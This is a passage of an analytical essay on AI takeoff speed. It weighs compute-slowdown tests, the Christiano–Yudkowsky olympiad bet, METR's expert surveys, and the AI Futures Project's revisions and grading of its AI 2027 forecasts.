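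A change in the mix of companies can also make a trend accelerate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company speeds up. A capability series could likewise accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

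Modellers can separate these causes from feedback by holding the known inputs fixed. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family of Llama, Meta's series of open models. Models in a family share a training method, so the differences between them show how much capability comes from compute alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that with constant training compute, the best models would still have gained about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, so compute's share of the gain is very uncertain.

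The next step is to predict how much of the remaining gain would come from growth in staff and experiment compute. If algorithms and compute each provide half of all progress and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. With λ = 0.75, this takes about 4.3 times the research effort that the old trend would have supplied. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the required effort is only about 2.2 times the old trend. If extra staff and experiment compute cannot account for the increase, AI's contribution is one possible explanation.

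AI progress could accelerate because of a lucky discovery or because of feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. Over a short period, the two look the same. A discovery raises the level of capability or its rate of growth once, while feedback should add more with each generation of AI. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this without the removed evidence.

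### A compute slowdown as a natural test

If the growth of compute slowed while AI kept improving, the capability trend would show how far progress depends on hardware.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI progress without self-sustaining feedback. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Since both compute and the horizon grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve that of the horizon. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they find that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend implies.

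The seven-year delay is a prediction that an actual slowdown could refute. It is not evidence against a software-only explosion, because their model assumes that one cannot happen.

The table below illustrates the test with Jones's equation and β = 1. Before the slowdown, compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year and contribute equally to capability. Then growth in compute and all other outside inputs falls to 1.7-fold a year, half the old rate on a log scale. The numbers are capability growth rates, as percentages of the rate just before the slowdown.

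| Feedback from AI | At once | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0, r = 1) | 75% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Partial (s · r = 0.5) | 75% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Self-sustaining (s · r = 1.2) | 75% | 102% | 170% | Keeps rising |

Progress slows almost as much with partial feedback as with none, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. Self-sustaining feedback would stand out after a year or two. A temporary acceleration could look the same until it reached its bottleneck, so observers would have to keep tracking progress after the initial recovery.

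A real slowdown probably wouldn't isolate the effect of having fewer chips. If investors withdrew their money, companies would probably lose researchers too. Progress might also keep its pace only because companies switched to looking for methods that suit small computers. Interpreting the result would require records of staff and of how companies divide their compute.

No sharp slowdown has happened so far. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, as in the second. Progress in capability did not slow when growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, but this is weak evidence, because new chips take time to install and companies can put a larger share of them into one training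 run.

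## Forecasts, surveys and bets

Public trends are not yet enough to tell the four hypotheses apart, but people who hold rival views can state their predictions in advance. Although these forecasts provide little evidence about how takeoff will go, they show whether the views led to different predictions and whether the people who predicted badly changed their minds.

### The search for a disagreement

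In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff in a series of online conversations and tried to find a bet that could be settled before it began. They found this difficult. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft and solar panels, and he took Yudkowsky to be saying that it would develop more like nuclear weapons. But Yudkowsky expected roughly business as usual until shortly before the end, and he thought the eventual outcome was easier to predict than the path to it.

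Yudkowsky named three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he did not expect a training run that expensive until after the main danger from AI had passed. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only when the end of the world was already close. They also looked for near-term events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found none on which they clearly disagreed.

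Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about AI's chances at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% probability that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of these contests, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

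The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is 0.16/0.08 = 2 if an AI wins gold, and 0.84/0.92 = 0.91 if none does. Someone who initially trusted both equally would therefore put 67% on Yudkowsky's view after a gold medal, but only 52% on Christiano's after four years without one.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He reasoned that gold would be evidence that takeoff is limited by engineering effort and social facts, and that the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning plays less of a role. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, the update on hard takeoff implies that he thought gold about 13% likely if takeoff will be hard and 6% likely if it won't. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not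 solve the hardest problems.

### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model earned 35 of 42 points, the threshold for gold, according to the company's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. He therefore lost on the 8% claim, while his 4% claim held up that year. He had promised a smaller update for this mixed result.

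Before the results, Christiano explained how he would judge them, in a long comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July and keep to the students' time limits. It would get no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. But he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The main ambiguity was that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which would have allowed later attempts. Christiano would have given that version about a 10% chance. The July results made the difference unimportant, and according to the comments on his post, the market resolved to yes with his confirmation. He thereby conceded the olympiad forecast, which is separate from revising his takeoff forecast.

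In the same Manifold comment, he partly blamed a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field (he had competed at the olympiad). He had also let Yudkowsky pick the question on which they differed most. But he acknowledged that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and said this mattered more.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new capabilities. It cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems had been as hard as the sixth. Google had already announced in May 2025 that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated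 40 in 2024. The five problems were therefore no harder than ones AI could already solve. Epoch AI does credit the new models with reliability, because each made only one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

Christiano had foreseen this possibility in 2022, when he wrote that one easy year out of four was fairly likely and that such years accounted for most of his probability of gold. But Epoch AI compares the result with what people knew in June 2025, while the bet was about what two people expected in 2021. By early 2025 AI could solve medium problems, which was already faster progress than Christiano had expected. I think the result is fair evidence that he was too pessimistic about AI mathematics and very weak evidence about the shape of takeoff.

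### Choosing a better event

The date of a gold medal is weak evidence about whether AI progress was gradual or abrupt, because either kind of progress eventually reaches that level of ability. Christiano's main claim was that progress is continuous in crowded fields with heavy investment. He pointed out beforehand that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet hardly tested the claim. A bet on the largest jump in some heavily funded capability, measured in years of earlier progress, would have come much closer to testing it.

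The ratio of two also compares the forecasters rather than their theories. Christiano said in the comments that the bet set a few hours of his thinking against a few hours of Yudkowsky's. One commenter expected most people in deep learning to give a probability above 16%, and many of them presumably did not share Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. If Yudkowsky's theory implied a probability of, say, 11% and Christiano's implied 10%, a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's theory by a ratio of only 1.1.

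Betting on events that both sides consider unlikely is also a slow way to learn which side is right. If Yudkowsky gave each event 16%, Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky was right, it would take about 67 independent bets to reach an expected likelihood ratio of ten (averaging on a log scale). If one side gave 80% and the other 20%, three bets would be enough. Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

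### Asking about acceleration directly

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting tournaments, about the speed of progress. The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

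The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% probability, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

METR then asked what they would think if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change little because many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters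 would still doubt it.

The experts' answer about month-long projects is odd. A rise from 20% to 20.5% means that success would be almost no evidence of acceleration, even though research ability drives the feedback loop. The experts may have already expected success. The medians of eight people's answers also need not be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs should be, so I wouldn't rely much on this number.

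The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold one. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become as capable as people in general, and expected this to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the extreme outcomes. People who agree about r could therefore still disagree about what would happen to the world.

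METR calls these results suggestive at most. Only five of the eight experts had a computer science doctorate, a master's degree in a field close to AI or research experience in machine learning, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The question also cannot distinguish temporary from self-sustaining acceleration, since either could produce two fast years. Extra spending on chips counts towards the total as well. But the question does distinguish both from steady growth, so it is a better question about takeoff than asking when human-level AI will arrive.

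AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, runs a yearly survey that bears less directly on speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. Participants in the 2025 round predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. AI therefore moved slower than they expected by the first measure and faster by the second. The 2026 round also covers uplift, which is closer to the quantity in dispute.

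### How one group changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons for changing its forecasts more fully than most forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI from about 2070, as he saw it in 2018, to 2027 by the end of 2022 and then back to December 2030 by January 2026. The next table shows later changes and separates new observations from changes to the models. (An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff.)

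| Date of update | Change in forecast | New observations | Changes to the model or the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's median for human-level AI moves from 2031 to 2033 | METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down | Corrections to the *AI 2027* timelines model |
| November 2025 | Lifland's median moves to 2035 | None given | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Longer time horizons, including that of Claude Opus 4.6 | A lower requirement for an automated coder (Kokotajlo) |
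| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, slower takeoff in the model | Staff surveys on uplift, revenue, a test of research taste | Two new ways to forecast an automated coder, and time to train each new model |

The April change was based the most on data. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, this lower requirement moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of his total shift. However, no measurement shows that one year is the right requirement.

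One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. No plausible correction to the measured horizons would have so large an effect.

In August, the AI Futures Project therefore added forecasts from revenue and from coding uplift. The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his estimates at a time.

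| Present uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Arrival of an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic's surveys) | November 2027 |
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The evidence for the 3.5-month figure is weak. The figure is based on a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and 4 is an average from a different survey. The project also had to correct for an unusually strong model.

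The forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I would give this agreement less weight than he does, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

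The largest revision to the takeoff speed forecasts in August came from a change to the model. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm helped immediately, whereas the new one simulates the training run needed to apply it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This is Ord's point about generation time, and the forecasters could have included it in 2025 without any new data. They also received some evidence for faster takeoff, from a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units. If s rises in proportion, the product s · r at his earlier median inputs increases from 0.79 to about 0.87, which is still too low for self-sustaining acceleration from taste alone.

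The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the model's results. Lifland and Kokotajlo both assumed a faster takeoff than the model gave. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, capped the length of takeoff in many runs to account for faster chip production. To allow for unknown delays, he also assigned a 25% chance to takeoff lasting at least six months, regardless of the model's result.

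The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival will not count against the forecasts if a government or company slows AI down. This is a sensible thing to forecast, but it makes the forecasts harder to check and the April and August dates harder to compare. The project had listed no further timelines update by late November.

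### Grading *AI 2027*

The forecasters have also compared events with their 2025 scenario. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the results behind this figure were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% at the start | 74.5% |
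| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The total depends on the averaging method. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the preferred total averages over categories. The time horizon result also depends on which curve is used for comparison. Against the originally published curve, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66 instead of 1.04.

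Uplift matters most for takeoff, and it was behind schedule, mainly because METR's developer trial led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of where uplift had started. The group told a reader that uplift at the end of 2025 was about as high as they had believed it already was at the start of the year. They thought the grade was arguably too harsh, since uplift had grown a good deal during the year.

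By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It turns this estimate into a forecast by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and predicts full coding automation 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, full automation would take 28 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take until early 2028.

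This method assumes that the scenario's later acceleration will happen and estimates only when. The predictions graded so far cover a period in which AI contributed little to research even in the scenario, so someone who expected steady growth could have made most of them. A pace of either 65% or 90% would therefore be only weak evidence about whether to expect self-sustaining acceleration or steady growth. The scenario differs most from steady growth in 2027, when automated research is supposed to speed up progress from month to month. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff will begin in 2027.
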